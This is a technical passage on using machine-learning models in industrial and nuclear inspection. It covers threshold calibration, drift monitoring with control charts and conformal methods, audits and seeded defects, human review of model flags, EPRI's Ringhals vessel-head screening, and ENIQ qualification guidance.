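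The last column matters most for deciding what to automate. Elen and colleagues do not report how confident their network was about the 128 samples it missed, and the confusion matrix alone cannot show whether a lower threshold or a referral rule would have caught them. Few inspection studies report such confidence data, but Pyle's pipeline study recorded the uncertainty score σ for both real and simulated cracks.

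A similar test on photographs would need no new pictures. Entrants in the MVTec AD 2 challenge had to upload their original anomaly scores as well as their decisions for both private test sets, and MVTec has the correct answers. MVTec could set accept and reject limits for an entry under regular lighting, then apply the same limits under mixed lighting to see how many more defects escaped and how many more images went to an inspector.

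## Detecting shift and resetting the threshold

At least one study does record how confident inspection models were when production changed. Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024), in *Trimming the Risk*, worked with two systems, one for the print on wooden popsicle sticks and one for glass bottles. They calibrated each model's confidence with temperature scaling and chose the lowest limit at which the accepted validation images reached an F1 score of 95%. Then they applied the same limits to images from a period when each system was doing badly on site:

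| | Sticks, validation | Sticks, production | Bottles, validation | Bottles, production |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Images above the limit | 90.8% | 82.3% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Wrong answers among them | 3.6% | 20.2% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
| Share of all wrong answers below the limit | 39% | 30% | 41% | 7% |

For the bottles, the automation rate barely changed while the error rate rose eightfold. Referring the 4% of bottle images below the limit would have caught 7% of the mistakes, little better than referring images at random. These were the worst periods the team could find, so the figures don't measure how often a limit fails this badly.

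A factory can safeguard the threshold by checking each item for novelty, watching the scores over time and auditing the parts the system accepts. If one of these checks raises an alarm, someone has to decide how to set a new threshold and what happens to production until then.

### A novelty check on each item

A novelty check compares an item with familiar data and refers it if it is too unusual, whatever the model predicts. Abbassi and colleagues added one after the confidence limit. It summarized each image by its colours and by 64 numbers from a network that compresses images, then rejected unusual combinations. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell from 32% to 15% for bottles and from 20% to 15% for sticks. But the system then accepted only 37% of the bottle images and 59% of the stick images.

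The hard part is deciding how unusual an input must be before it is flagged. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, compared two ways of setting this threshold in a neighbouring field, the diagnosis of bearing faults from vibration. Their data covered six conditions, a healthy bearing and five faults. They left one condition out of training at a time and used the entropy of the averaged predictions as the novelty score.

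The first limit uses only familiar validation data. If a quarter of the familiar entropies are below *Q*₁ and three-quarters are below *Q*₃, then

limit = *Q*₃ + 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).

The second is the entropy that best separates familiar from unfamiliar validation items, as measured by F1 score. The table gives the share of test items above each limit, averaged over the six left-out conditions:

| Model | Unfamiliar, first limit | Familiar, first limit | Unfamiliar, tuned limit | Familiar, tuned limit |
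|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropout | 71.4% | 9.0% | 67.4% | 7.0% |
| Bayesian network | 70.4% | 14.9% | 61.0% | 8.3% |
| Ensemble, one design | 93.9% | 14.6% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| Ensemble, two designs | 97.5% | 10.3% | 89.1% | 1.8% |

Suppose 10 of a factory's 10,000 daily items are of an unfamiliar kind. With the best ensemble, the first limit would send nearly all 10 for review, along with about 1,030 familiar items. The tuned limit would send about 9 unfamiliar items and 180 familiar ones. The first limit therefore requires roughly 1,000 extra reviews for each additional unfamiliar item it catches.

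Jalayer and colleagues recommend the tuned limit for less critical uses, but to compute it, they needed validation examples of the same fault that they later treated as unknown. A factory with such examples could train the model on them instead. When the team added noise instead of a new fault, the tuned limit for the best ensemble ranged from 0.002 for slight Gaussian noise to 0.44 for strong Gaussian noise, so a user would also need to know the noise strength in advance. The F1 score also depends on how common unfamiliar items are, and here they made up a sixth of the data.

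The first limit avoids all this, but it doesn't control the number of needless referrals. It would flag 0.35% of familiar items if entropies followed a normal distribution, but it flagged 10.3% because most entropies were close to zero and a few were much higher. A limit set by rank, like the tolerance limits Deng used for false calls, also needs only familiar data, and it lets the factory choose what share of familiar items to flag.

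With the first threshold, the best ensemble flagged only 48% to 59% of slightly noisy signals, compared with 87% to 100% of very noisy ones. Even the results on familiar data may overstate performance, because the team cut each recording into overlapping pieces and split them randomly between training and testing. Signals from a different bearing would probably differ more from the training data.

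### Control charts for the scores

A novelty check can miss a gradual change in which no single item is very unusual. Since the 1920s, factories have used control charts to find such changes. A chart plots a measurement over time and triggers an alarm when the measurement crosses a limit, traditionally set three standard deviations from the average.

Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, applied shift detection to a classifier of laser welds at Osram Automotive. Once in use, the classifier misjudged welds with two beads, which its training images did not include, and images with off-centre welds. Mascha added an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as a novelty score.

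The system rejects an image and sends it to an expert if its uncertainty score is above the 97th percentile of the training scores. A chart plots the average score of the last 50 images, and an alarm signals that a repair is needed, such as realigning the camera. The system retrains the classifier if another alarm comes soon after a repair or if enough rejected images have accumulated.

Mascha tested the chart by gradually shifting and rotating the weld images. Each repair reset the distortion to zero:

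| When repairs took place | Repairs | Defects detected | Sound welds accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 0 | 53.7% | 76.4% |
| At fixed intervals | 4 | 75.3% | 94.5% |
| On an autoencoder alarm | 4 | 92.5% | 99.7% |
| On a confidence alarm | 14 | 92.6% | 99.7% |
| After every 50 images | 147 | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| No distortion | – | 94.4% | 99.9% |

The chart based on the classifier's own confidence worked equally well but triggered more than three times as many repairs. In a real factory, a technician would first have to find the cause, so recovery would be slower than in this test.

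Three-standard-deviation limits assume roughly normal data, but novelty scores are often not normally distributed. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) replaces these limits with one set by the same rank rule as in split conformal prediction. The calibration set contains measurements from a period when the process was stable, and a measurement's score is its distance from the median of that set. The chart raises an alarm when a new measurement's score is above the limit.

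An α of 0.0027 matches the false-alarm rate of the traditional limits and requires at least 370 measurements. If a factory plotted all of its 10,000 daily parts, it would still get 27 false alarms a day. If it plotted the average of every 50 parts, it would get one false alarm about every two days, but it would need 18,500 stable parts to get 370 averages.

When there are many sensors, Burger trains an anomaly detector on stable data and plots a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new score. An alarm sounds when the p-value falls below α. Burger also proposes plotting the width of a model's prediction interval, because an "uncertainty spike" may come before any change in the product. Both signals can be computed without knowing the correct answer for the new part. Burger tested the charts only on simulated data and calls for trials in real factories.

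### Limiting false alarms over the whole life of a monitor

A chart with a fixed false-alarm rate per point will raise a false alarm sooner or later. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, study monitors that limit the chance of ever raising one. The method works like gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be high or low compared with a fixed set of reference scores. If *p* is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, a bet of size η multiplies the money by

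1 + η(*p* − ½).

Without a shift, *p* averages ½, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the gambler ever has 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs. (In practice, the formula also subtracts a small penalty because the reference set is only a sample.)

Suppose that after a shift every new score is at the 80th percentile of the old ones. With η at 1, each item multiplies the gambler's money by 1.3, and the alarm sounds after 12 items. If losing bets during a long quiet period had left the gambler with only 0.01 units, the alarm would take 29 items. Liu and colleagues reduce this delay by holding back some of the money for bets that start later. After 4,000 to 8,000 quiet items, their monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier monitors did. They also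 prove that the delay must grow with the logarithm of the quiet period's length.

Using the same calibration set repeatedly creates a further complication, which Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve exactly. With *n* calibration scores, the chance that item *t* has a given rank among them is

(1 + number of earlier items with that rank) / (*n* + *t*).

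With 99 calibration scores, the first item has a 1% chance of scoring above them all. If it does, the second item has about a 2% chance of doing the same, because the highest calibration score may have been low by luck. Betting at these odds keeps the false-alarm guarantee without a separate penalty. Kuang and Xia also prove that the size of the calibration set limits how reliably any monitor of this kind can detect a shift.

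### Shifts that leave the scores unchanged

A monitor can detect only changes in what it measures. In Kuang and Xia's example, scores spread out symmetrically, as might happen if a flickering lamp raised half of them and lowered the other half. The average rank stays in the middle, so a bet on high or low scores gains nothing. They add a second bet on how far each rank is from the middle. If normally distributed scores double their spread, the average distance rises from 0.50 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

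Betting on the scores will not detect the worn ultrasonic probe described earlier if the mix of signals stays much the same. Confident mistakes on rare defects are nearly as hard to find. In the factory that inspects 10,000 parts a day, the system normally refers 2,078 of them, varying randomly by about 40. Two different changes would each increase the number of defective parts let through from 2 to 10 a day. If defects become five times as common, referrals rise to 2,390, which is obvious within a day. If the escape rate rises from 2% to 10%, referrals fall to 2,070, which is too small a drop to notice.

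The referral rate is still worth watching because tracking it takes no extra work. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends investigating any sudden change in how often a model flags carpet. It also recommends refreshing the reference images on a schedule, because yarn lots and dye batches change what normal carpet looks like.

Many alarms will also come from harmless shifts. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out that only some shifts make a model worse, and try to identify those shifts by measuring how much different models disagree. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful ones. It also distinguishes inputs outside the known range from a change in how inputs relate to answers. Detecting a shift does not establish its cause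 or consequences (*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, 2026).

### Auditing accepted parts

The direct way to find escapes is to inspect some of the parts the system has accepted. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that a model's errors can be measured directly only by checking its outputs against correct answers.

The factory accepts 7,922 parts a day, of which 2 are defective. If it checks a random 1% of them, or 79 parts, it will find a defective one every 50 days on average. If the number of defective parts it accepts rises to 10 a day, it will find one about every 10 days, by which time about 100 will have left the factory. It needs 150 days at the old rate and 30 days at the new one to be 95% sure of finding at least one. If the auditors overlook a fifth of the defects, all these times are 25% longer.

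A single find doesn't prove that anything has changed, because at the old rate there is an 18% chance of at least one in any 10 days. Suppose the factory raises an alarm after three finds in 30 days, a period that includes roughly 2,400 checks. The chance of a false alarm in that period is about 2%, but the chance of detecting the fivefold rise is only 58%.

If the scores still rank mistakes well, auditing the less certain accepted parts finds more escapes per check than auditing at random. If half of the escapes are in the least certain tenth of accepted parts, 79 checks a day there would find five times as many escapes as 79 random checks. They would never find the other half, which includes the confident mistakes, so some of the audit should remain random. The auditor should also use a different inspection method where possible, since a blurred camera image can hide a defect from a person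 as well as from the model.

### Seeded defects

Sending known defective parts through the line is a much faster check. Suppose the factory seeds 50 in one day and raises an alarm if the system accepts four or more. The chance of a false alarm is about 2% if the escape rate is 2%, and the chance of detecting a rise to 10% is 75%. One day of seeding therefore detects this rise more reliably than a month of random audits.

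Seeded defects can also reveal a worn probe. If a reference block with a 2.5 mm crack used to give an average signal of 25 units and now gives 20, the drop is clear after a few passes, because averaging nine readings reduces the random scatter from 3 units to 1.

Seeding tests only the types of defect that the factory seeds, and if those are easy to detect, the inspection system may pass every day while subtle defects escape. Seeding also can't detect a rise in the number of real defects, because the factory decides how many to seed. It therefore works best alongside a small random audit. Someone also has to remove every seeded part afterwards, or the test itself will create escapes.

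### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the factory can refer everything, lower the automation rate or stop the line. Suppose the alarm is real and 10 defective parts now escape each day, out of 7,930 accepted. As before, a review costs 5 and an escape 5,000. These are the daily costs on top of the usual referrals, if inspectors catch every defect:

| Response | Extra reviews | Escapes left | Extra reviews plus escapes |
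|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 0 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Refer the less certain half, scores still useful | 3,965 | 2 | 29,825 |
| Refer the less certain half, scores useless | 3,965 | 5 | 44,825 |
| Refer everything | 7,930 | 0 | 39,650 |

If the less certain half still contains 8 of the 10 escapes, lowering the automation rate can catch most of them with less review than referring everything. If the uncertainty scores no longer indicate which decisions are likely to be wrong, referring everything is better. The factory usually does not know which is true right after an alarm, so it makes sense to refer everything first and use those reviews to find where the mistakes are.

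If the alarm is false and only 2 parts escape a day, referring every part to inspectors wastes nearly 30,000 a day. It also requires almost five times as many inspectors as usual. A factory that cannot find the extra inspectors would have to run the line at about a fifth of its normal speed.

Stopping the line costs the profit on every part. In this example, stopping is cheaper than referring every part for review only if the profit per part is less than the review cost of 5. Stopping may still be necessary if the inspectors can't see the problem either, for example because they review images from the same faulty camera.

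The factory also has to decide what to do about parts it has already accepted. If the system last passed a seeded-defect test yesterday, about 8,000 parts are in doubt. If the only check is a monthly audit, the number could be 240,000.

Finding the cause comes before changing the model. Experts traced the popsicle-stick failures to a slightly damaged ink dispenser that smudged the prints, and the remedy is to repair the printer. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a 3D-printing case study in which the system instead starts fine-tuning the model as soon as an alarm sounds and pauses the monitoring. An inspection line that did this while still accepting parts would have no monitor when it most needed one.

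### Recalibrating with a few sound parts

If the change is legitimate, such as a new lamp, the factory needs a threshold that suits it. The easiest fix is to keep the detector and correct its features. SPARC, a method by Han and colleagues, does this using two to eight images of parts from the new lot that have been verified as sound. It needs no images of defects and no retraining.

SPARC looks at how the features at each position vary among these images and treats that variation as irrelevant. If μ is the average feature at a position and the columns of *V* are the directions in which the images differ, the corrected feature is

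*f* − *VV*ᵀ(*f* − μ).

Eight images differ in at most seven directions, and the correction does not change any other direction. The same correction applies to the stored training features, so the factory has to keep them.

On MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S, the average AUROC of seven detectors rose by 13.8 percentage points. PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on the aircraft-engine blades in AeBAD-S. On two datasets without deliberate shifts, the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. The average AUROC still improved when three of the eight supposedly sound images were defective, although the detectors located defects less accurately.

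The calibration images came from the test set, where the same scenes can appear under several kinds of lighting. When the team excluded those scenes from the test, the gains shrank but remained positive for most detectors. The method can also do harm if defect-free parts naturally vary in ways that resemble defects.

These gains are in ranking, and the correction changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. Eight sound parts are too few to set a new one. Even setting the threshold at the highest of their eight scores shows only that the false-call rate is below 31%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence still requires 299 sound parts, which should be separate from those used for the correction. Bounding the escape rate still requires defects.

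### Retraining on production images

Retraining can correct larger changes, but the new images need labels. The cheapest labels are the model's own predictions. Abbassi and colleagues compared retraining on all the production images with retraining only on those that passed both the confidence limit and the novelty check. The table gives F1 scores:

| | Original validation images | Production images |
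|---|---:|---:|
| Sticks, before retraining | 93.2% | 45.8% |
| Sticks, all images | 91.7% | 48.8% |
| Sticks, filtered images | 88.0% | 59.7% |
| Bottles, before retraining | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Bottles, all images | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Bottles, filtered images | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Without the filters, the bottle model learned from its own wrong labels and got worse on both sets. Filtering prevented this, but about 15% of the labels that passed were still wrong. On production images, neither retrained model came close to the 90% that the engineers had required on validation images before a trial. The production scores may be slightly too high, because they were calculated partly on images used for retraining.

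Each production line had a new type of defect, smudged print on the sticks and an open mark in the body of the bottles. A model cannot learn a new defect from labels it assigns itself, as Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge, so a person has to label examples.

Human labels helped much more in Mascha's weld study. When about half of the images came from a second camera with different lighting and positioning, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over sound and defective welds, was 79.6%. Retraining with 500 labelled images raised accuracy to 89.6% when the images were chosen at random, and to 92.6% when they were the first 500 that the autoencoder rejected.

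Retraining also takes time. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that a correction can take weeks to months in regulated factories because they have to revalidate the model, and that some qualified inspections require a frozen model. The paper proposes letting quality engineers edit a detector's stored examples by adding patches from a sound part that caused a false call or removing patches that resemble a missed defect. Each edit also changes the scores of other parts, so the factory would still need to check its threshold afterwards.

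### A guarantee that continues from batch to batch

If deliveries may differ, a factory can calibrate on each one separately. An ordinary conformal guarantee then applies to each delivery but not to all of them together. If each delivery has a 5% chance of a miss, the chance of no miss in 50 independent deliveries is about 8%.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, limit the chance of ever making a mistake, even if the data change between batches. Their motivating examples include a company that receives shipments of parts from a supplier. It works like this:

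1. Measure *n* parts from the new batch and compute their scores, where a high score means a bad fit.
2. For a further part chosen at random, consider each possible score *v* and divide it by the average of all *n* + 1 scores, including *v*.
3. Multiply the result by the ratios from all earlier batches.
4. Keep every *v* for which the product is below 1/α.
5. Measure the part to obtain its true ratio, and carry that forward to the next batch.

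If the parts within a batch are exchangeable, the ratio averages 1, so the running product, like the gambler's money, stays the same on average. The chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

The guarantee makes the sets wide. With 99 measured parts, an average score of 1 and α at 5%, the first batch's set includes every score up to 24.75. With fewer than 20 measured parts, it would include every possible score, because the ratio cannot exceed *n* + 1. The product also tends to shrink over time, which makes later sets wider.

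Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters, treating each of 50 writers as a batch. Coverage was 94%, against a target of 85%. Most of the prediction sets were informative, but some contained all 62 possible characters. In inspection, a part with such a set would have to be referred. The guarantee also covers only one randomly chosen part per batch, so it does not limit how many predictions are wrong for the other parts in a shipment of 10,000.

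## Human review and the approval of screened inspections

In the factory that inspects 10,000 parts a day, the model accepts 2 of the 100 defective parts and refers the other 98. Whether those 98 stay in the factory depends on the inspectors. If *e* is the model's escape rate and *m* is the share of referred defects that inspectors miss, the escape rate of the whole system is

*e* + (1 − *e*)*m*.

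With *e* at 2% and *m* at 20%, about 22 defective parts leave the factory each day, including 20 that an inspector approved. A stricter threshold that halved the model's escapes would reduce the total by less than one part a day, while cutting the inspectors' miss rate to 15% would reduce it by five.

If the same inspectors looked at all 10,000 parts and still missed 20% of the defects, 20 would escape. Automation therefore lets slightly more defects escape unless the inspectors' miss rate falls to about 18%. That is plausible, since they have a fifth as many parts to check and come across defects more often, but the factory would have to measure their miss rate to confirm it.

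### How many referrals inspectors can handle

At one minute each, 2,078 referrals take nearly 35 hours. Four inspectors on eight-hour shifts could review 1,920 a day, so the backlog would grow by 158 parts a day. The factory could hire a fifth inspector or loosen the threshold until the system refers at most 19% of parts. It could also let the inspectors hurry, which would probably raise *m*.

Human review also needs some spare capacity, because referrals can rise sharply when the data change. The thyroid system described earlier referred 31% of familiar images and 84% of images from a second dataset. If a factory caps referrals at what its inspectors can handle, a similar rise would force it to slow the line or accept parts that met the threshold for referral.

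### Checking an automated aid

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, asked 68 trainee inspectors to check what they believed were the results of an automated aid. (Nondestructive testing is another name for NDE.) They had seven eddy-current images of a weld, which show how flaws disturb an electric current in the metal. The images contained 36 indications, and a report listed the position and size of each one the aid had supposedly found. Bertović had put seven mistakes in the report:

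| Mistake in the report | Number | Average number accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed indication | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 |

The trainees accepted just over half of the mistakes, and every trainee accepted at least one. This may be because many skipped required checks. In screen recordings of 44 trainees, only 57% zoomed in on every indication and only 39% measured every one, although the instructions required both. Those who accepted two or three of the aid's misses had zoomed in less often than the others.

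The trainees also overruled the aid when it was right. On the 31 indications that it had found and measured correctly, 52 of the 68 trainees made at least one mistake, usually by changing a correct size. Overall, they raised the detection rate from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86%. Bertović thinks some trainees may have misunderstood the task, so experienced inspectors might overrule a correct aid less often. The experiment also had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether the trainees would have done better alone.

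Warning trainees that the aid could be wrong made no measurable difference. Bertović told half of them that it was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct, and the two groups rated its performance about equally. Trainees who caught a mistake among the first seven indications accepted an average of 2.9 of the aid's seven mistakes, compared with 4.1 for those who caught their first one later. It may be worth letting new reviewers see the model fail early in their training, although careful people would tend both to catch mistakes sooner and to accept fewer of them.

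In another of Bertović's experiments, 55 people checked an ultrasonic report that they believed came from a colleague. They corrected many of its misses and false alarms, though they left as many sizing errors as they found. Telling some of them that the colleague was highly experienced did not make them less careful. These results are encouraging for double checking, but about a third of the report was wrong, and the checkers could see that it was poor. Someone who reviews a good model's output sees far fewer mistakes and has less reason to stay suspicious.

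### When flaws are rare

Both experiments included many indications, so they are weak evidence about attention when there is almost nothing to find. Reactor vessel heads are a more realistic case. The head is the thick steel lid of a pressurized water reactor, and 60 to 80 metal tubes pass through openings called penetrations. Analysts check ultrasonic scans of each penetration for cracks. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), the scans of one head amount to about four miles of data, of which perhaps a quarter of an inch needs a closer look. The analysts work in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down.

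In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe cases at the Shearon Harris and Palisades plants in which examiners overlooked flaws in recorded ultrasonic data. Investigators named long working hours as one of the causes. The researchers recommend double reading by independent reviewers, a quiet room, more perceptual training and finishing each interpretation without interruption.

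These cases support screening, because a model does not get tired and can give the analyst a short list with a higher proportion of flaws. If it flags 2% of the data and catches every flaw, flaws are 50 times as common in what the analyst reads. But people may lose skills they no longer use. Tunukovic and colleagues cite research in which operators who relied on automation did worse at manual work than those who had worked without it. They suggest that people should step in periodically to keep in practice.

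### EPRI's field trials

The Electric Power Research Institute, a US non-profit organisation, developed a screening model for vessel heads with a contractor. In a technical brief of October 2022, EPRI describes training it to recognise the arc-shaped echoes from the tips of cracks and disruptions in the wave that travels along the surface. The model marks suspicious regions, and an analyst decides what they are. EPRI tried it on several sets of data:

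| Data | Share flagged | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Past inspections in which analysts overlooked or misjudged flaws | 13% | Flagged every flawed region |
| New vessel head, 65 penetrations | Under 1% | Only unflawed data counted |
| Field trial, previous inspection, original model | 5% | Flagged earlier repairs correctly |
| Field trial, current inspection, retrained model | 2% | Same findings as the regular inspectors |
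| Practice specimens with many flaws | 13–59% | Flagged every flawed region |

The past inspections are the best evidence for the model, because it caught flaws that people had got wrong in several successive inspections.

The field trial ran alongside the normal inspection at a US plant in early 2022, and the two teams worked independently. The model reduced the data for review across 78 penetrations from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. The analysts spent about four minutes on each penetration, or a little over five hours in total. EPRI Journal cites a PNNL estimate of about 90 minutes per penetration for a conventional reading, which would come to 117 hours. The two teams' findings matched, which is reassuring, but both teams could have missed the same flaw.

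About 56% of the flags came from the weld or from mechanical marks on the tube, which an expert has to look at and dismiss. Only about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube.

EPRI attributes the 13% flag rate on the past inspections to an inspection set-up that was rare in the training data. The higher rate matters for staffing because, if review time grows in proportion to the flagged data, going from 2% to 13% would increase the work from five hours to 34. In this case, the unfamiliar data added review work but did not lead to missed flaws.

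The drop from 5% to 2% came from retraining the model on site with three files from the plant's previous inspection. A harmless condition at the end of the tubes had repeatedly triggered flags. EPRI checked the retrained model against benchmark data before using it. In an officially approved inspection, nobody could have retrained the model on site, because changing the model invalidates its approval.

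### Ringhals

In 2025 the Swedish utility Vattenfall used the technology for official inspections at two units of its Ringhals nuclear plant. EPRI Journal describes this as the first AI application in a nuclear plant to require regulatory approval. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) reports that EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system, Wesdyne was the inspection vendor, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the approval.

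Sweden requires two tests of a new inspection method. In the open test, inspectors try it on metal mock-ups with known flaws, which they may study beforehand. In the blind test, they must find flaws in similar mock-ups without knowing where the flaws are. Ringhals had no suitable mock-ups, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and the Swedish Qualification Centre reviewed and approved them.

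In the blind test, the model had to flag every known flaw before any analyst could start work, and it did. The analysts then received the flagged areas and access to the entire dataset. They made their own calls, and all of them passed.

The qualified model was frozen, so it always gives the same output for the same data. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI told EPRI Journal that qualification would be impossible if the model kept changing, because the approved version would no longer be the one in use.

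Vattenfall wanted the model to screen all the data before an analyst saw any, which EPRI's program manager, Leif Esp, considered an aggressive first step. The analysts did not trust the model at first and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days, they were confident that it was not missing anything. In the second outage, the Ringhals plant relied on the model from the start, and the inspection took less time. EPRI Journal gives no flag rate for Ringhals, and its figure of about 3% is an average from earlier field trials in which the model was already set to favour detection over fewer flags.

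The system automated only the decision to dismiss unflagged data. Analysts still had to decide whether a flagged signal was a flaw, and they could open any other part of the scan. On the five-level scale introduced at the start, this is partial automation.

It is not public whether the flags depend on an uncertainty estimate. EPRI's 2022 brief and EPRI Journal give neither the threshold for flagging nor the type of score compared with it. The model was trained to recognise crack echoes and then tuned towards detection, which suggests, but does not confirm, that it uses a plain detection score with a low threshold. If so, an unfamiliar flaw with a score below the threshold would go unflagged, however uncertain the model's prediction was. Ringhals is therefore good evidence that a plant can get approval for automated screening, but it does not test referral based on uncertainty.

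The blind test also did not measure whether analysts would catch a flaw that the model had missed, because the model had to flag every flaw before they began. The analysts could look at the rest of the data, but they did not have to notice anything there to pass. Bertović's trainees had to check everything and still accepted 58% of the aid's misses, so access to the full scan may be a weak safeguard.

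The perfect score is stronger evidence the more flaws the test included, but EPRI Journal does not report the number. Detecting 29 out of 29 would support a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, as explained earlier. The days of full review in the first outage add little evidence, because real flaws are so rare. If a vessel head had two flaws, a model that misses 10% of flaws on average would still flag both 81% of the time.

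### A commercial tool for welds

Trueflaw's Box system also has a model for welds that join two different metals. Elen and colleagues tested it at PNNL on mock-ups of pipe joints, most of which had cracks caused by thermal fatigue. They scanned the welds from both sides, following the procedure used to produce the model's training data. A senior inspector then compared each reported flaw with the known ones.

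The version from April 2025 detected 92.5% of the flaws, with 95% bounds of 81.46% and 99.19%, and missed three. Its false-call probability was 44%. Its precision, a separate measure giving the share of reports that were real flaws, was also 44%, so about 56% of its reports were false. The published figures fit 37 detections and 47 false calls.

The reviewer would have more work than these numbers include, because Elen and colleagues did not count repeated reports of the same flaw or reports with a size of zero. In their example, Box listed six indications, of which two counted as detections and four were not counted. However, a few of the very small false calls looked like real flaws.

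Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a later version found every flaw but made more false calls. Lowering the first version's threshold could have had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the new version is better at telling flaws from sound metal. Finding 40 out of 40 flaws would support a detection rate of at least about 93% with 95% confidence, if the 40 are independent.

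False calls take up the expert's time and may also affect how seriously people take the next report. The research Bertović reviewed is divided on this second effect. One pair of researchers concluded that operators will not trust a system with a reliability below about 70%, while another team found that people relied too heavily on an aid whether it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

### Agreement between models

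Tunukovic and colleagues, at the University of Strathclyde, used disagreement between different models to decide what a person should see. They scanned two carbon-fibre panels containing 36 artificial defects, made by embedding small pieces of plastic, and analysed the scans with three models:

| Model | Data it reads | Defects missed | False positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder | Cross-sections | 3 | 7 |
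| Faster R-CNN | View from above | 0 | 4 |
| 3-DUSSS | Full volume | 0 | 9 |

In the partly automated version, the first two models work independently. If both report a defect in the same place, the system accepts the finding, and if only one does, a person decides. Both models found 22 of the 24 defects in the first panel and 11 of the 12 in the second. That left 14 findings for a person to review, of which 3 were real defects and 11 were false positives.

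In the more automated version, 3-DUSSS resolves the disagreements and the operator only supervises. 3-DUSSS confirmed the three real defects, and the system rejected all the false positives, so the final result had no errors. The analysis took 94 seconds for one panel and 57 for the other, compared with 221 and 380 seconds if 3-DUSSS had been run on everything.

None of these models estimates its own uncertainty. The autoencoder flags a cross-section if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the median, and Faster R-CNN reports anything with a confidence above 0.001. The system uses agreement between models instead of an uncertainty score, much as an ensemble does, but its models differ in design, training data and view of the part, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The paper also describes a version with one model and a confidence threshold for referral, but the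 team did not test it.

Faster R-CNN found all 36 defects by itself, so on these panels the other two models helped only by removing false positives. The test could not show what happens when the first two models both miss a defect. The two models would then agree, so neither the person nor 3-DUSSS would check it.

The first two models could well miss the same defect, because they use the same software to remove the echo from the back of the panel. Two of the autoencoder's three misses were close to the back wall, where removing the echo also removes part of the defect's signal. Faster R-CNN still found them, but both models could miss a fainter defect in the same place. Porosity is a particular concern because inspectors usually recognise it by a weaker echo from the back wall. Tunukovic and colleagues plan to test natural defects such as porosity. Finding 36 out of 36 defects supports a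 detection rate of at least 92% with 95% confidence, but only for plastic inserts like those tested.

### What ENIQ asks of a qualification

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which is run by nuclear utilities, publishes guidance on approving inspection methods. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also called Recommended Practice 13, covers models that analyse inspection data. It remains current, and ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) lists it among the recommended practices. Its contributors included people from Trueflaw, which later developed the Ringhals system, and from the Swedish Qualification Centre, which approved it.

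The guidance distinguishes four uses:

| Use of the model | What needs qualification |
|---|---|
| Checks a separate human analysis | Arguably nothing, unless the model's results influence the people |
| Alerts a person who reads all the data | The model, because it influences the person |
| Selects the data that a person reads | Detection and position, plus type and size if the model reports them |
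| Analyses the data alone | Detection, position, type and size |

Ringhals belongs in the third row. ENIQ concludes that qualification is necessary even in the first row, because people who are supposed to work independently may still rely on the model. EPRI (2025) is less strict, and in a guide for nuclear plants it tells utilities that they can use its model as a backup check without qualifying it. Bertović's results support ENIQ's caution, since the trainees followed the aid's mistakes even though checking it was their whole task.

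A qualification has two main parts, a written technical justification and practical trials. The justification should explain why the algorithm was chosen and how it might fail. It should also show that the training data cover the flaws and flaw-free conditions the inspection will encounter, and that the training, test and qualification data are independent of one another. The qualification body controls the qualification data and uses them only for qualification. Developers also have to justify any simulated data and state how confident they are in the measured performance.

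The model must be frozen first. ASTM's *E3327/E3327M-21* (2021), a guide to software that helps people recognise defects, likewise covers only systems whose code and parameters are fixed after qualification. ENIQ mentions that a second model might learn from new inspection data in parallel, its results going unused until the next qualified version, but ENIQ's guidance does not cover this.

For the practical trials, ENIQ recommends replacing the usual open and blind tests with one blind trial, but Sweden kept both tests at Ringhals. To pass, the system may have to detect every flaw at or above the target size. The trial can also include smaller flaws, to show how much margin the system has, and types of flaw that were scarce in the training data, which may be the hardest for a model even if people find them easy.

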